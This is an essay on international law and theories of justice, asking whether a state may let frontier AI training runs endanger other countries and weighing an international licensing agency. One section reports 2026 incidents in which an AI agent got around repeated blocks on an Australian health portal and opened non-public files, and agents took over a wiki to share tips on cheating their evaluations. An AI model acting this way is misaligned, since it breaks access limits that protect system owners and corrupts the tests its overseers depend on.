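The 2001 articles set out a duty of due diligence. A state must take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm abroad, or at least to minimise the risk, but it does not have to guarantee success. The more hazardous the activity, the more care the state owes. For the most dangerous activities, the International Law Commission expects much stricter policies and much more vigorous enforcement. A state must also look for such activities instead of waiting to hear of them, keep up with changes in technology, and sometimes act before the science is certain.

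The *Alabama* arbitration of 1872, over warships that British yards had built for the Confederacy, shows how demanding due diligence can be. Britain said it meant the care governments ordinarily take in their domestic concerns, while the United States wanted diligence in proportion to the magnitude of the matter. The tribunal leaned towards the American view and criticised Britain for overlooking its duty to amend its laws when they were insufficient. By the standard the United States argued for then, a government could not excuse an AI disaster abroad by saying that it had enforced every AI law it had.

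Under the Commission's procedure, the state where the activity takes place must require operators to get its authorisation first, and must base its decision on an assessment of possible harm abroad. If the assessment finds a risk, the state must notify the countries likely to be affected, share the technical information, and wait up to six months for their reply before deciding. It must consult them in good faith if they ask. If an operator breaks the terms of its authorisation, the state must act, and stop the activity if necessary.

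For frontier AI, this amounts to a compulsory national licence with notice to other countries. If large training runs carry a low probability of disaster, a government that relies on companies' voluntary promises does not meet the standard. The procedure would also need adapting, because six months is nearly twice as long as the 100-day run described earlier, and if a disaster could spread anywhere, every country would be "likely to be affected".

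The procedure does not let foreign inspectors into a data centre. The state does its own monitoring and chooses who carries out the assessment. The Commission explicitly denied affected states a veto, so if consultations fail, the state may go ahead after taking their interests into account. If the dispute continues, either side can insist on an impartial fact-finding commission, which can only make recommendations. In the hard case, the company's home country would owe other states prompt notice of the failed test and a serious explanation of why its regulator accepted the fix. It would owe them a suspension only if it had promised one in a treaty. The two scientists at Trail also gained access through an agreement between the two governments.

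### Why a careful government may still take too much risk

Suppose a government regulates competently and honestly and counts only the interests of its own people. A simple example, with invented numbers, shows what can go wrong. A training project brings the world a benefit *B* and carries a probability *p* of a catastrophe that would cost the world *L*. The state that decides on the project keeps a share *b* of the benefit and bears a share *s* of the loss. It goes ahead when

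s · p · L < b · B, which is the same as p · L < (b / s) · B.

For the world as a whole, the project is worthwhile only when *p · L* is below *B*. Let *s* be 0.04, roughly the American share of the world's population, and let *b* be 0.4. The state then accepts expected global losses of up to *b / s*, or ten, times the total benefit. If the benefit is $1 trillion and the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, the world breaks even at a 1 per cent probability of catastrophe, but the state accepts up to 10 per cent. At that limit, the state's expected gain and expected loss are both $400 billion, while the rest of the world has an expected gain of $600 billion and an expected loss of $9.6 trillion.

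This government made no mistake and did not betray its voters. They have the same reason to approve as it does, so making it more accountable to them would not help. However, the result depends heavily on how much of the benefit stays in the country, as the table shows for *s* = 0.04.

| Share of the benefit the state keeps | Largest expected loss it accepts |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 25 times the total benefit |
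| 0.40 | 10 times |
| 0.10 | 2.5 times |
| 0.04 | Equal to the total benefit |
| 0.02 | Half the total benefit |

A state that keeps the same share of a project's benefit as it bears of the loss will make the choice that is best for the world as a whole. If its share of the benefit is smaller than its share of the loss, it will be too cautious and reject some projects that would be good for the world. A defender of national control could reasonably argue that AI is closer to the second case, because a new medicine developed with AI cures people in every country that can buy it.

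That defence depends on how the benefits spread. If foreigners take a larger share of the same total, the state has less to gain and accepts less risk. If foreigners gain something extra while the state still gains its $400 billion, the state still accepts expected losses of $10 trillion. The world then breaks even only if the extra gains abroad raise the total benefit to $10 trillion. Even then, a country that received almost none of the benefit would still bear its share of the risk.

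However bad a catastrophe would be, the state in the example tolerates ten times the probability that the world as a whole should, because *b / s* does not depend on the size of the loss. Llerena (2023) is right to argue, in *Global Governance of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence*, that if a rogue AI system could destroy humanity, it would not matter which state built it, and every state would have an interest in preventing it. Even a selfish government should therefore be very careful about a catastrophe that could kill its own citizens.

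Real governments care somewhat about foreigners. If the government in this example gave gains and losses abroad a tenth of the weight it gives those at home, its limit would fall from ten times the total benefit to about 3.4 times. The Commission's requirement to take other states' interests into account can therefore lower the limit even without a veto, but only if governments apply it when they decide.

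### Agents that crossed borders in 2026

On 18 June 2026, a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, repeatedly blocked an internal OpenAI model that was researching public spending on medicines. The model got around the blocks, opened public and non-public files, and wrote files to the internal server, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said the government had no evidence of harm to any individual and did not believe the model had reached personal information.

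OpenAI's delay in reporting the breach was nearly as troubling as the breach itself. Its security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, according to documents the government later tabled in parliament and Information Age described in *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The company waited until 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach, to email an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the message in a daily check the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after OpenAI had sent it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents in which agents did things their users had not intended, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled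 over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

OpenAI agents took over a German wiki and used it as a message board to share tips on cheating in the tasks that OpenAI was using to assess them, Fortune (2026) reported. Outside researchers found about 17,000 posts on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI had known about the incident for weeks before it came to light in early September. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* recounts that the company said in its public statement that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

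These cases show that work inside one country's laboratory can reach another government's computers without anyone intending it, and that the other government may not notice. OpenAI said that its models had interacted with the Australian services during training and evaluation, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the ‘best’*, so rules that cover only released products would have missed the behaviour. A duty to notify, the lightest measure on the scale, would have dealt with much of what angered the Australians.

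Incidents like the Medicare portal breach are weak evidence about catastrophes, because nobody can work out the probability of a global disaster from a break-in at a poorly defended website. The portal was an outdated system, and Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Kwon said the breach was not very sophisticated. The harm probably falls below what the Commission means by "significant", which requires a measurable detrimental effect on health, property or industry, for example.

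The incidents support one step in the argument that frontier AI could become catastrophic: a capable agent may continue its task after being refused, and its developer may take weeks to find out. A catastrophe would require much more, including far greater abilities and probably some success in evading shutdown. The Australian and German accounts describe nothing of that kind. But the small damage so far is poor evidence of safety, because a short record usually won't include an unlikely disaster.

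### When one country's lead threatens the others

Other peoples could lose control of their affairs even if every frontier model did exactly what its developers wanted. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine the fear that the United States might gain a "decisive strategic advantage" from AI, meaning it could get its way through every form of power and keep that position indefinitely. A small lead might grow quickly if capable systems helped build more capable ones. The leading state might then design new weapons, carry out devastating cyberattacks or manipulate foreign politics. Some writers think it could even escape nuclear deterrence.

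Patell and Guest are doubtful, because a state with such an advantage would have to be confident that it could keep the harm from retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, below a disastrous level, and that depends on many demanding technical conditions. But they point out that the fear can be dangerous even if it is mistaken. A government that expected to lose its independence might attack first and accept the risk of nuclear war. Knowing that private companies were doing the work might not reassure it either. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind that mastered the board game Go, as a sign of American state power.

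If a decisive lead is possible, other states can use the sovereignty objection against the country that might gain it. The principle Americans invoke, that a people should decide its own affairs, also applies to Kenyans, Brazilians and Chinese. Their complaint would not depend on any hostile act. Political philosophers use "domination" to mean being subject to another's power to interfere at will, whether or not that power is used. A superpower that could override every foreign parliament would therefore dominate other countries even if it treated them generously. President Trump's claim that whoever wins superintelligence wins gives other governments a reason to take the possibility of a decisive lead seriously.

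Patell and Guest explain why a promise of restraint from the leading state would be hard to believe. Penalties that look large today might seem trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer and stronger. The people in its government would change, and their aims might too. An aggressive state could also behave well until it had the advantage and then break its word. Patell and Guest still think promises may help when rivals are unsure whether a decisive lead is possible. But for a state that expects one, a limit that applies before the lead appears is worth much more than a promise about what happens after.

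The example agency would only partly satisfy such a state. It checks whether a run is dangerous and whether the model is secure against theft. A perfectly obedient, well-guarded model could pass both checks and still give its owner a decisive lead, which the protection against theft would help preserve. States that want oversight to protect their independence would also have to ask for treaty terms such as a cap or shared access to the most capable systems.

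### Disagreement about the danger

Critics of oversight can fairly say that experts disagree about whether frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, and that no one has a tested way to quantify the risk. They can also ask why a people should give up a decision because of a danger that may not exist.

Disagreement among experts doesn't alone make the danger small enough to ignore. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one group of experts puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent and another puts it at 5 per cent. A government that trusts both groups equally should use a probability of about 2.5 per cent, which is above the 1 per cent at which the project in the earlier example stops being worthwhile for the world. The government would have to be more than 80 per cent confident in the sceptics for the project to be worthwhile.

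The same arithmetic could be used to justify stopping almost anything, since anyone can imagine a tiny chance of an enormous loss. The Commission's articles partly guard against this by accepting caution without full scientific certainty but requiring a danger that a properly informed observer could foresee. An agency should likewise have to point to evidence about the particular run. It has such evidence in the hard case, because the model got around the controls on a test.

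Disagreement about values is a better argument for national control, since a foreign expert has no standing to correct a people's choice of how much risk to accept. But a people can accept a risk only for itself, and when the danger is global, the country most willing to take risks decides for all the others. Honest mistakes also become more likely as more governments decide separately. If five governments each have an independent 10 per cent chance of judging a dangerous project safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41 per cent. Requiring a second approval from an international agency would lower that figure, but it would also block some safe projects.

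### Whether national regulation is enough

Australia's response to the Medicare breach shows what one country can do without an international agency. In November Albanese accepted the recommendations of a rapid review, including mandatory incident reporting and model evaluations, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). One of the 18 recommendations is a new criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm their model then causes, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. OpenAI says it would welcome mandatory reporting.

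These laws could work fairly well against incidents like the one in June, where a company with customers in Australia did limited damage that it could later report. They would be much weaker against a disaster. Australia can fine a foreign developer or shut it out of the market, but it cannot enter a data centre in Texas, and a penalty after a global catastrophe would be useless. A poorer country, whose market the developer could do without, would have even less influence.

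Regulation in the developer's own country could do far more, since that government can stop a training run. But a regulator that serves only its own public, however competent, will tend to accept too much risk, for the reasons in the worked example. The legislature could correct this by ordering the regulator to count harm to foreigners fully, but other states would then need a way to check that the regulator complied. That need is a good argument for inspection and shared test results, and a weaker one for letting a foreign body overrule the regulator.

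### Rivals and carbon emissions

A government might accept all this and still fear that restraint would let its rival dominate. If the United States halted a training run and China did not, Americans would lose the benefit and might end up exposed to a Chinese system that was no safer. Patell and Guest address a related objection, that reassuring adversaries concedes too much to them. They reply that the United States would offer reassurance for its own sake, to avoid a ruinous war, and that during the Cold War it sometimes arranged its nuclear forces for stability rather than victory. However, their proposal concerns how a state would use powerful AI, not whether it should slow its development.

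Fear of a rival is a strong argument against stopping alone, but a much weaker one against an agency that binds both countries, provided each can verify that the other complies. Without such an agency, this fear increases the danger, because each government sees the rival's possible victory as a reason against caution and so accepts riskier training runs than it otherwise would. Whether an agency can reduce that danger depends on whether the rival joins and on how members may enforce the rules if it refuses, including the limits on using force against a dangerous project.

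The critics' best comparison is carbon emissions. Emissions cross every border and do serious harm, yet states still run their own energy policies, and under the Paris Agreement each sets its own target. As Stilz's examples showed, people affected by another country's decision don't automatically get a say in it. But emissions are also subject to international law. The International Court of Justice advised in 2025 that the duty to prevent significant harm to the environment applies to greenhouse gases.

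A single power station adds a minute amount to climate change, which builds up over decades, and governments can tighten their policies as they learn more, whereas a single training run might, on the pessimists' view, do damage that no later policy could undo. Cutting emissions also affects how people heat their homes, travel and farm, while the example agency would deal with a handful of developers. If the pessimists are right, an international veto over training runs would therefore prevent more harm per decision than one over power stations, and intrude far less on ordinary life. The evidence for their view is much weaker than the evidence about carbon. Even with that stronger evidence, the emissions targets that states have set themselves together fall short of what the Paris Agreement's temperature goals require.

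## What statist theories of justice allow

A government that allows a dangerous training run for its own citizens' benefit might say that it owes them more than it owes foreigners, and many philosophers would agree. Statism is the view that the full demands of justice hold only among people who share a state, so a defender of the sovereignty objection would naturally look there for support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* traces the modern debate about justice between countries largely to John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls, Thomas Nagel, Michael Blake and David Miller have each since explained why people owe their compatriots a kind of equality that they do not owe to others.

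### Sharing wealth and creating danger

Suppose the average income is $60,000 in one country and $6,000 in another. An egalitarian duty would require the richer country to narrow the gap, or at least to justify it to the poorer one. Statists deny that countries have this duty to each other. Now suppose a factory in the richer country leaks a poison that kills people in the poorer one. The victims' families have a complaint that would be just as strong if the two countries were equally rich.

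The same difference appears in an example Rawls (1999) uses against global equality in *The Law of Peoples*. Two liberal societies start out equally wealthy. One industrialises and saves, while the other prefers a more leisurely life, and some decades later the first is twice as rich. Rawls thinks it would be wrong to tax the industrial society for the benefit of the leisurely one, because each freely chose its own course and should live with the results. But suppose the new factories also have a small chance of poisoning the leisurely society. Rawls's reasoning then counts against the industrial society, because its neighbours may die from a choice they did not make.

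Statists can therefore reject global equality and still forbid states to endanger foreigners without contradicting themselves. But the two questions overlap, because preventing danger takes money and means giving up opportunities, and governments have to divide those burdens. A statist can accept that every country must keep its AI development safe and still dispute who should pay for the inspectors.

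### Rawls's agreement among peoples

Rawls asks what rules peoples would choose for their relations if they chose fairly. He speaks of peoples because he thinks states, as traditionally understood, pursue power and wealth, whereas a people can offer others fair terms and keep to them. He imagines representatives who know that they speak for liberal peoples but do not know the size of their people's territory or population, or how strong their people is. He argues that they would agree on eight principles. Peoples are free and independent, and they are equal. They must keep their treaties, stay out of each other's affairs, fight only in self-defence, observe limits on how they fight, honour human rights, and help societies whose poor conditions prevent them from having a just or decent government. Rawls thinks that non-liberal peoples would accept the same principles if they are "decent",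 meaning that they are peaceful, respect human rights and consult their members.

Rawls holds that a people's rights of sovereignty come from the Law of Peoples, so a government has only the powers that a reasonable version of that law allows. The sovereignty objection instead starts with a people's authority over its own affairs and asks whether an outside body may limit it. Rawls denies governments the traditional rights to make war for their own interests and to treat their populations as they like. He also denies that any people has a right to self-determination "at the expense of subjugating another people". His example is the American South, which seceded to preserve slavery. By the same principle, a state that sought a decisive lead in AI to rule other countries could not defend its project as self-determination.

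None of Rawls's eight principles forbids a people from accidentally endangering others, but he says the list is incomplete, and his imagined negotiation suggests an addition. The representatives want to keep their citizens safe, and they do not know whether their country has frontier developers or is only exposed to the mistakes of developers elsewhere. They would have little reason to let any country take risks that endanger all the others.

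Rawls's representatives would not settle the matter by adding up the world's gains and losses either. Rawls argues that no people would accept, as a first principle, that benefits to another people outweigh hardships to itself. The training project in the earlier example brings the world $1 trillion and risks a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion. If the probability of catastrophe is 0.5 per cent, the expected loss is $500 billion, which leaves the world an expected net gain of $500 billion. But a people with 1 per cent of the world's population and no share of the benefit can expect to lose $5 billion and gain nothing. A utilitarian, who judges by the total, would tell this people to accept the project, but its representatives could reasonably refuse.

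This reasoning also protects the country that wants to develop AI. Outsiders could not make it give up a valuable project merely because that would slightly raise the world's total welfare. Nor would the representatives ban every activity that puts foreigners at some risk, since they would then have to ban air travel. Rawls's method supports a limit on the danger but leaves the exact limit open.

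Rawls's theory clearly allows a people to join the example agency. He rejects a world state, by which he means a body with the general legal powers of a central government, because he expects it would become either a despotism or a fragile empire full of civil strife. An agency that licenses large training runs has nothing like those powers. Rawls also expects peoples to create organisations for trade, lending and collective security, and to use them on their own initiative.

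In his brief remarks on nuclear weapons, Rawls writes that liberal and decent peoples could ban them among themselves, but must keep some as long as there are outlaw states, meaning regimes that refuse to comply with a reasonable Law of Peoples. These remarks suggest that a member of an AI treaty might accept licensing but refuse a moratorium that left it exposed to a hostile government outside the treaty.

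A state does not become an outlaw merely by refusing to join, and the principle of non-intervention protects it. But Rawls would let international organisations condemn a state, impose economic sanctions on it and, in grave cases, intervene by force. Bernstein explains in *Law of Peoples* that Rawls intends such pressure to defend human rights. Pressure over reckless research would serve that purpose only if the research very seriously threatened foreigners' lives. Rawls is also hard to apply here in practice because he describes an agreement among liberal and decent peoples, while the agency would be of little use without both leading AI powers, whatever he would have thought of their governments.

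### Authority and coercion

In *El problema de la justicia global*, a translation of *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005), Nagel (2015) begins with Hobbes's argument that just institutions depend on the coordinated behaviour of very many people. Even those who sincerely want to behave justly need to know that the others will too, and only a legal system with a monopoly of force can assure them of it. Nagel concludes that a social order can be just or unjust in the full sense only under a sovereign.

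Nagel argues that fellow citizens have a special claim on each other because the state makes laws in their name and forces them to obey. Each citizen can therefore ask why the laws leave some people so much poorer than others. Foreigners cannot ask this, because the state neither rules them nor claims to act for them. Nobody has a duty to enter such a relation with foreigners, either. Nagel compares it to marrying and having children, which nobody is obliged to do but which creates heavy obligations. On this view, even if the example agency were the beginning of a shared political order, justice would not require a country to join it.

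Other duties do not depend on a shared state. Nagel thinks that well-off people must help anyone in desperate need, and that basic human rights protect everyone against violence. Pomona College's *Nagel on Global Justice* (2018), a set of course notes, explains that on political theories such as his, human rights apply to everyone, while economic and social rights apply only within states. A Kenyan who objects that an accident in an American laboratory might kill her is asking for protection from harm, not for an equal share of American wealth.

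The argument from Hobbes could also lead to a different conclusion about AI than about income. Hobbes was not much troubled by the lack of a world sovereign. He wrote that kings watched each other like gladiators but also protected their subjects' industry, so their rivalry did not cause the misery that individuals would suffer without government. If a training run abroad could kill a country's people whatever their own government did, this reasoning would fail, because the state could no longer provide the safety that made a world sovereign seem unnecessary.

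A government that refuses to join can still use part of Hobbes's argument and say that it cannot be expected to restrain its developers without assurance that its rivals will restrain theirs. But an agency that could inspect the rivals' data centres would provide that assurance.

In *Distributive Justice, State Coercion, and Autonomy* (2001), Blake argues that everyone has a claim to live autonomously, which roughly means being able to form a plan of life and follow it. Coercion interferes with that, so whoever coerces people must be able to give each of them a justification they could reasonably accept. States coerce their residents all the time by punishing them, taxing them, and enforcing the laws that decide who owns what. Because these laws affect how much residents have compared with one another, the state must justify the inequalities to those who have least. It does not owe this justification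 to people abroad who do not live under its laws.

But foreigners' autonomy still matters to Blake, who thinks everyone should have the conditions needed for an autonomous life. In *Coercion, Justification, and Inequality*, Simon Caney, who defends global equality, disagrees with Blake about when egalitarian principles apply but says they share a commitment to autonomy and to universal liberal values. A disaster that kills people or destroys their society deprives them of the conditions for an autonomous life.

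Under Blake's theory, a state that joins the agency mainly has to justify its coercion to its own developers, since enforcing a suspension means forcing a company to stop work. Preventing serious danger to other people is among the easiest justifications for coercion, provided there is good evidence of the danger. The agency does not coerce the residents of a state that refuses to join, but member states may coerce them by putting pressure on that state. If they do, they owe those residents a justification too.

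### Nations and the results of their choices

Miller gives nationality the role that coercion plays for Blake. In *Justice for Earthlings*, he argues that principles of justice are always rooted in particular social contexts, and that national boundaries make global justice different from justice within a society. In *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007), he explains that members of a nation share an identity and a public culture, which help them agree on what matters and how to compare what each person has. People around the world do not agree on this. They might dispute, for example, whether a country with excellent schools and long working hours is better off than one with worse schools and more free time. Miller therefore rejects global equality, but he defends a minimum of basic human rights for everyone, fair terms of cooperation between countries, and the opportunity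 for each nation to govern itself.

Miller also argues that a self-governing nation must take responsibility for what it does. He distinguishes outcome responsibility, which is responsibility for the gains and losses that result from one's conduct, from remedial responsibility, which is the duty to put a bad situation right. A nation can have outcome responsibility for the effects of its policies at home and abroad. He thinks citizens are easier to hold responsible in this way when their political system is open and democratic, and that even those who voted against a policy may have to share its burdens.

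The vote in the hard case therefore helps the sovereignty objection less than it first seems to. The majority's support for the run gives the decision democratic authority, but it also makes the nation more clearly responsible if something goes wrong, so the voters could not tell foreign victims that only the company was to blame.

Taking responsibility afterwards works when the damage is small enough to repair. Canada could easily pay for the damage from the smelter at Trail. A catastrophe that cost $100 trillion would be roughly three times the annual output of the United States, and no payment would help the people it killed. If a nation cannot compensate for the worst damage a risk could cause, other nations have a strong reason to want a say before it takes that risk.

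Miller could fairly easily accept membership in the example agency, because the agency would barely affect a nation's public culture. He would probably be less comfortable with a body that decided what purposes AI should serve. A nation that refuses to join keeps its right to govern itself, but it is still responsible for the results and must still respect the human rights of foreigners.

### Whether a state may take the risk anyway

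The best candidate for a right to impose catastrophic risk comes from Hobbes. He thought that where there is no sovereign, nothing is unjust and each ruler may do whatever seems necessary to survive. A government could argue on this basis that it has to train a dangerous system before its rival does. But every other government would have the same freedom and could destroy the first government's data centre. Hobbes's argument would allow a state to take the risk but would not oblige other states to tolerate it. A government that wants other states to respect its sovereignty needs them to have that obligation, so it cannot rely on Hobbes's argument.

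A concession by Nagel offers a more modest defence. *Collective responsibility and the scope of justice* (Miklosi, 2016) quotes his point that people may impose serious consequences on others through economic competition without asking them to accept or authorise the result. A new bakery can ruin an old one across the street. If serious effects do not in themselves require a justification to those who suffer them, a government might ask why the effects of a training run should require one.

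Nagel, however, is discussing what creates demands for social justice, not what people may do to each other. A baker may take his rival's customers, but he may not store explosives in the cellar, even if they would probably never go off. A country whose AI companies outcompete foreign ones is like the baker who wins customers, but a country hosting a training run that could cause a disaster abroad is much closer to the baker storing explosives.

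None of these four theories, then, supports a right to impose catastrophic risk on foreigners, but they do not set a threshold for acceptable risk. A regulator cannot determine from Rawls's principles or Nagel's list of human rights whether a 0.01 per cent chance of disaster is acceptable.

The theories also leave open who should decide. A statist can consistently agree that a country must protect foreigners from its AI systems and insist that a national regulator do the job. But Nagel's point about assurance applies here, because foreigners cannot rely on the regulator's good intentions alone. That point supports outside inspection of training runs. It also gives some support to letting an outside body make decisions, if inspectors could see a danger but the national government would not act on it.

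### When the agency has power of its own

Nagel and Blake argue that authority and coercion give rise to demands of justice, which creates a difficulty for anyone who uses their theories to oppose international institutions. If the example agency ruled people as a state does, it would have to treat them justly, and perhaps more equally than governments now treat foreigners. Countries without frontier developers could then ask for a share of the benefits from the runs it licensed. If the agency did not rule people as a state does, the complaint that citizens had come under foreign rule would be much weaker.

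Nagel would probably say the agency is not enough like a state to create such demands. He sees bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) as products of bargaining between governments. They do not claim to act in the name of all the individuals they affect, and he doubts that even the rules of international trade involve the kind of collective action that would make principles of social justice apply. The example agency would also act mainly through its members' governments. Blake, too, thinks existing international institutions do not coerce individuals as domestic law does.

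Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel dispute this view in their reply to Nagel, *Extra Rempublicam Nulla Justitia?* ("No justice outside the state?", 2006). They point out that most countries cannot realistically leave the WTO and must accept its rules as a package. It is therefore somewhat artificial to say that the WTO deals only with governments, because in practice it makes rules for their citizens. Cohen and Sabel also deny that the only choices are humanitarian aid and the full equality that citizens owe each other. They describe intermediate norms of inclusion, under which an international body with real power should give weight to the interests of everyone its rules affect, give reasons for its decisions and let those people hold it to account, even if it has no duty to make them equally rich.

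A. J. Julius's *Nagel's Atlas* (2006) rejects the idea that demands of justice depend on whether a ruler acts in his subjects' name. Julius objects that a tyrant could then escape those demands by ruling openly through force and never asking his subjects to regard the laws as theirs. Nagel had partly anticipated this problem. He wrote that even a colonial government expects its subjects to uphold its laws, and so in a sense imposes those laws in its subjects' name. That answer covers most real governments, but not a ruler who relied on fear alone. Julius instead thinks that people who get others to serve their purposes must be able to justify this to them. Critics have replied that he does not explain clearly enough which kinds of influence need such a justification.

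Julius's objection has an uncomfortable consequence for Nagel when applied to the example agency. If three powerful states ran the agency in their own interests and openly said so, then on a strict reading of Nagel's theory it would owe the rest of the world less than an agency that tried to represent everyone. Cohen and Sabel more plausibly hold that what an institution owes people should depend on what it does to them. The example agency does not set wages or taxes, so it would not have to equalise incomes across the world. But it would decide who may build a very valuable technology, so it should be able to justify its licensing rules to the countries they hold back.

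Nagel ends his essay with a suggestion that supporters of the agency could use. He argues that, historically, rulers gathered power first and their subjects demanded legitimacy and justice only afterwards. Global justice may develop in the same way, from effective institutions that are unjust at first but tolerable to the most powerful states. On this view, an agency that began as an arrangement between the United States and China might be worth having even if smaller countries had little influence over it, because they could later demand a larger role in it.

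Reform might not follow. Kings needed their subjects' taxes and soldiers, so subjects had some power to bargain. Most countries would have much less to offer an agency that needed the cooperation of only a few developers and chip makers. The five states that received permanent seats and vetoes on the UN Security Council in 1945 still have them, and the Council's only enlargement, in 1965, added seats without a veto. If AI also gave the leading states a growing advantage, the other countries' position could weaken over time. On Cohen and Sabel's argument, though, an agency with real power would owe these countries reasons and a hearing from its first day, before any reform.

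### What a statist can still object to

Even a statist who accepts a duty not to endanger foreigners can reject particular versions of the agency. A treaty could easily give it a mandate that grows without anyone deciding to expand it. At two dollars an hour for each chip, the computing for the smallest run that needs a licence would cost about $140 million. If the price of computing power halved every two years, the same run would cost a little over $4 million after ten years. An agency that parliaments had created to supervise a handful of very large companies would then be licensing universities and medium-sized businesses. The board might also want to lower the threshold, because developers learn to build equally capable systems with less computing power.

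Both changes might be sensible, but the member states did not originally agree to either. A supporter of Miller could object that the agency was now reaching into ordinary economic and scientific life. On Blake's theory, the members would have to justify a new kind of coercion to a new group of people, and the danger from the largest training runs would not be enough. The statist can reasonably demand that important changes to the threshold go back to national parliaments.

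Unequal burdens are harder to judge because some inequality is unavoidable. Most inspections would take place in the few countries that have enormous data centres. Rawls accepts that members of an organisation may have different roles and pay different dues once they are equals in a basic sense, and that larger peoples will contribute more. His imagined negotiation can be used to tell acceptable differences from unfair ones. Representatives who did not know whether their country had a frontier developer could agree to inspections wherever data centres were located. They would be very unlikely to agree to a rule that reserved licences for companies that already had them, because their own country might be a late entrant.

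The statist's case remains strongest on accountability. Citizens can vote out a government that makes bad decisions about AI, but not the board of an international agency. The hard case arises when the board overrules a national regulator that has investigated the same evidence. If the board only announced its decision, voters would have good reason to feel that someone else was ruling them, even though their own legislature had ratified the treaty. They could fairly ask for the evidence and the reasons, and for a way to challenge both.

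A statist who makes this complaint also has to apply it to domestic government. Rawls requires a people's government to be effectively under its political control, and he rules out one that serves large concentrations of corporate power "veiled from public knowledge and almost entirely free from accountability." If a country's AI developers set its AI policy, its government would fail that requirement even with no international agency involved.

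## What cosmopolitan theories of justice require

Cosmopolitanism holds that individuals everywhere are the ultimate units of moral concern, whatever state they belong to. Statists instead begin with the ties among people who share a state and then work out what those people owe to everyone else. In *Cosmopolitanism and sovereignty*, Pogge (1992) divides cosmopolitanism into three claims: the ultimate units are human beings, not families, nations or states; every living human being counts equally; and everyone must recognise this, not only a person's compatriots.

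On the cosmopolitan view, a state matters because of what it does for people, so the sovereignty objection cannot simply start from a people's right to decide its own affairs. Defenders of the objection have to show that leaving a decision with the state serves or respects individuals, including foreigners.

### Where a state's authority comes from

Charles Beitz, one of Walzer's four critics, argues in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979) that a state can claim autonomy as a right only if its institutions are just, or would probably become just if outsiders left them alone. He rejects the comparison, made by many earlier writers, between states and persons, who may pursue their own ends without interference. Unlike a person choosing how to lead one life, a state consists of people who often want different things, and a government that demands to be left alone may only want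 freedom to act against some of them.

Beitz was mainly concerned with how states treat their own residents, but his reasoning also applies across borders. A government could be scrupulously fair to its citizens and still expose Kenyans to a serious risk of death for the citizens' benefit. It could not defend its independence on that matter by appealing to the justice of its institutions. It would keep its claim to independence in other matters, and Beitz does not think injustice gives other states a general licence to interfere, since they may well make things worse.

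*Moral Cosmopolitanism* reports that some cosmopolitans see sovereignty as the biggest obstacle to political justice, while others are friendlier to it. Mikalsen (2019) argues that respect for individuals requires sovereignty. On his account, justice gives each person a right to be independent of other people's arbitrary choices. Only public institutions with the power to coerce can secure that right, so anyone who cares about persons must also accept non-intervention and self-determination. This is a good argument against a foreign government taking over a country's courts, but it is much less useful for defending a dangerous training run. If a Kenyan's survival depends on what a company in Texas decides, she is subject to other people's arbitrary choices, and her own state cannot protect her.

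In *Justice Beyond Borders* (2005), Simon Caney argues that political institutions should protect people's rights effectively and let people take part in making the rules that govern their lives. He thinks a world of fully sovereign states does badly on both tests, and he favours international institutions strong enough to hold governments to their duties. The example agency could pass the first test and fail the second if it prevented disasters but listened only to the governments of a few rich countries.

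### Dividing authority between levels

Pogge wants to spread governmental authority over many nested territorial units, some larger than today's states and some smaller. He expects this to reduce oppression and severe poverty, improve the prospects for peace and make the world more democratic. Munich is already governed this way to some extent, since its city council, the Bavarian parliament, the federal government and the European Union each decide only some matters. Pogge would give each kind of decision to the smallest unit that still includes, as equals, everyone it significantly and legitimately affects.

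His rule is close to subsidiarity, the principle that a decision belongs at the lowest level able to make it well. Pope Pius XI gave the principle its classic statement in 1931, and it is now part of the European Union's founding treaty. Outside the areas reserved to it, the Union may act only if the member states cannot sufficiently achieve an aim and the Union can achieve it better because of the action's scale or effects. Anyone who wants to move a decision to a higher level therefore has to show why the lower level cannot handle it.

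David Held proposed similar tests in *Democracy and the Global Order* (1995), the main statement of what he called cosmopolitan democracy. He worried that national elections settle less and less, because the people who vote on a policy are no longer the same people who live with its results. He wanted regional and global assemblies and courts alongside national ones, and referendums that cross borders. To decide which level should handle a problem, he would look at how widely it affects people, how strongly it affects them, and whether lower levels of government could deal with it adequately.

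The use of AI in a country's schools fails the first of Held's tests, so it remains a national matter. A training run that could cause a global disaster passes the first two, if the danger is real. The third is harder to apply, because the national regulator has legal powers over the company, probably knows the staff, and can visit the data centre at short notice. But a regulator that serves only its own public tends to accept too much danger to foreigners, so it cannot be trusted to decide alone how much is acceptable.

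Under subsidiarity, therefore, national regulators would do most of the inspecting and testing, while the international agency would set the limit on danger and check that the regulators apply it. In the hard case, the agency would review the regulator's reasons for accepting the company's fix rather than examine the half-trained model from scratch. It would have to explain what the regulator got wrong before it could order a suspension.

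Pogge's proposal to disperse sovereignty would also move some authority from national governments to smaller political units, which governments that invoke sovereignty rarely mention. For example, a county in Texas may have a better claim than Congress to decide whether the county will host a data centre that uses much of its water and electricity.

### Sovereigns as trustees

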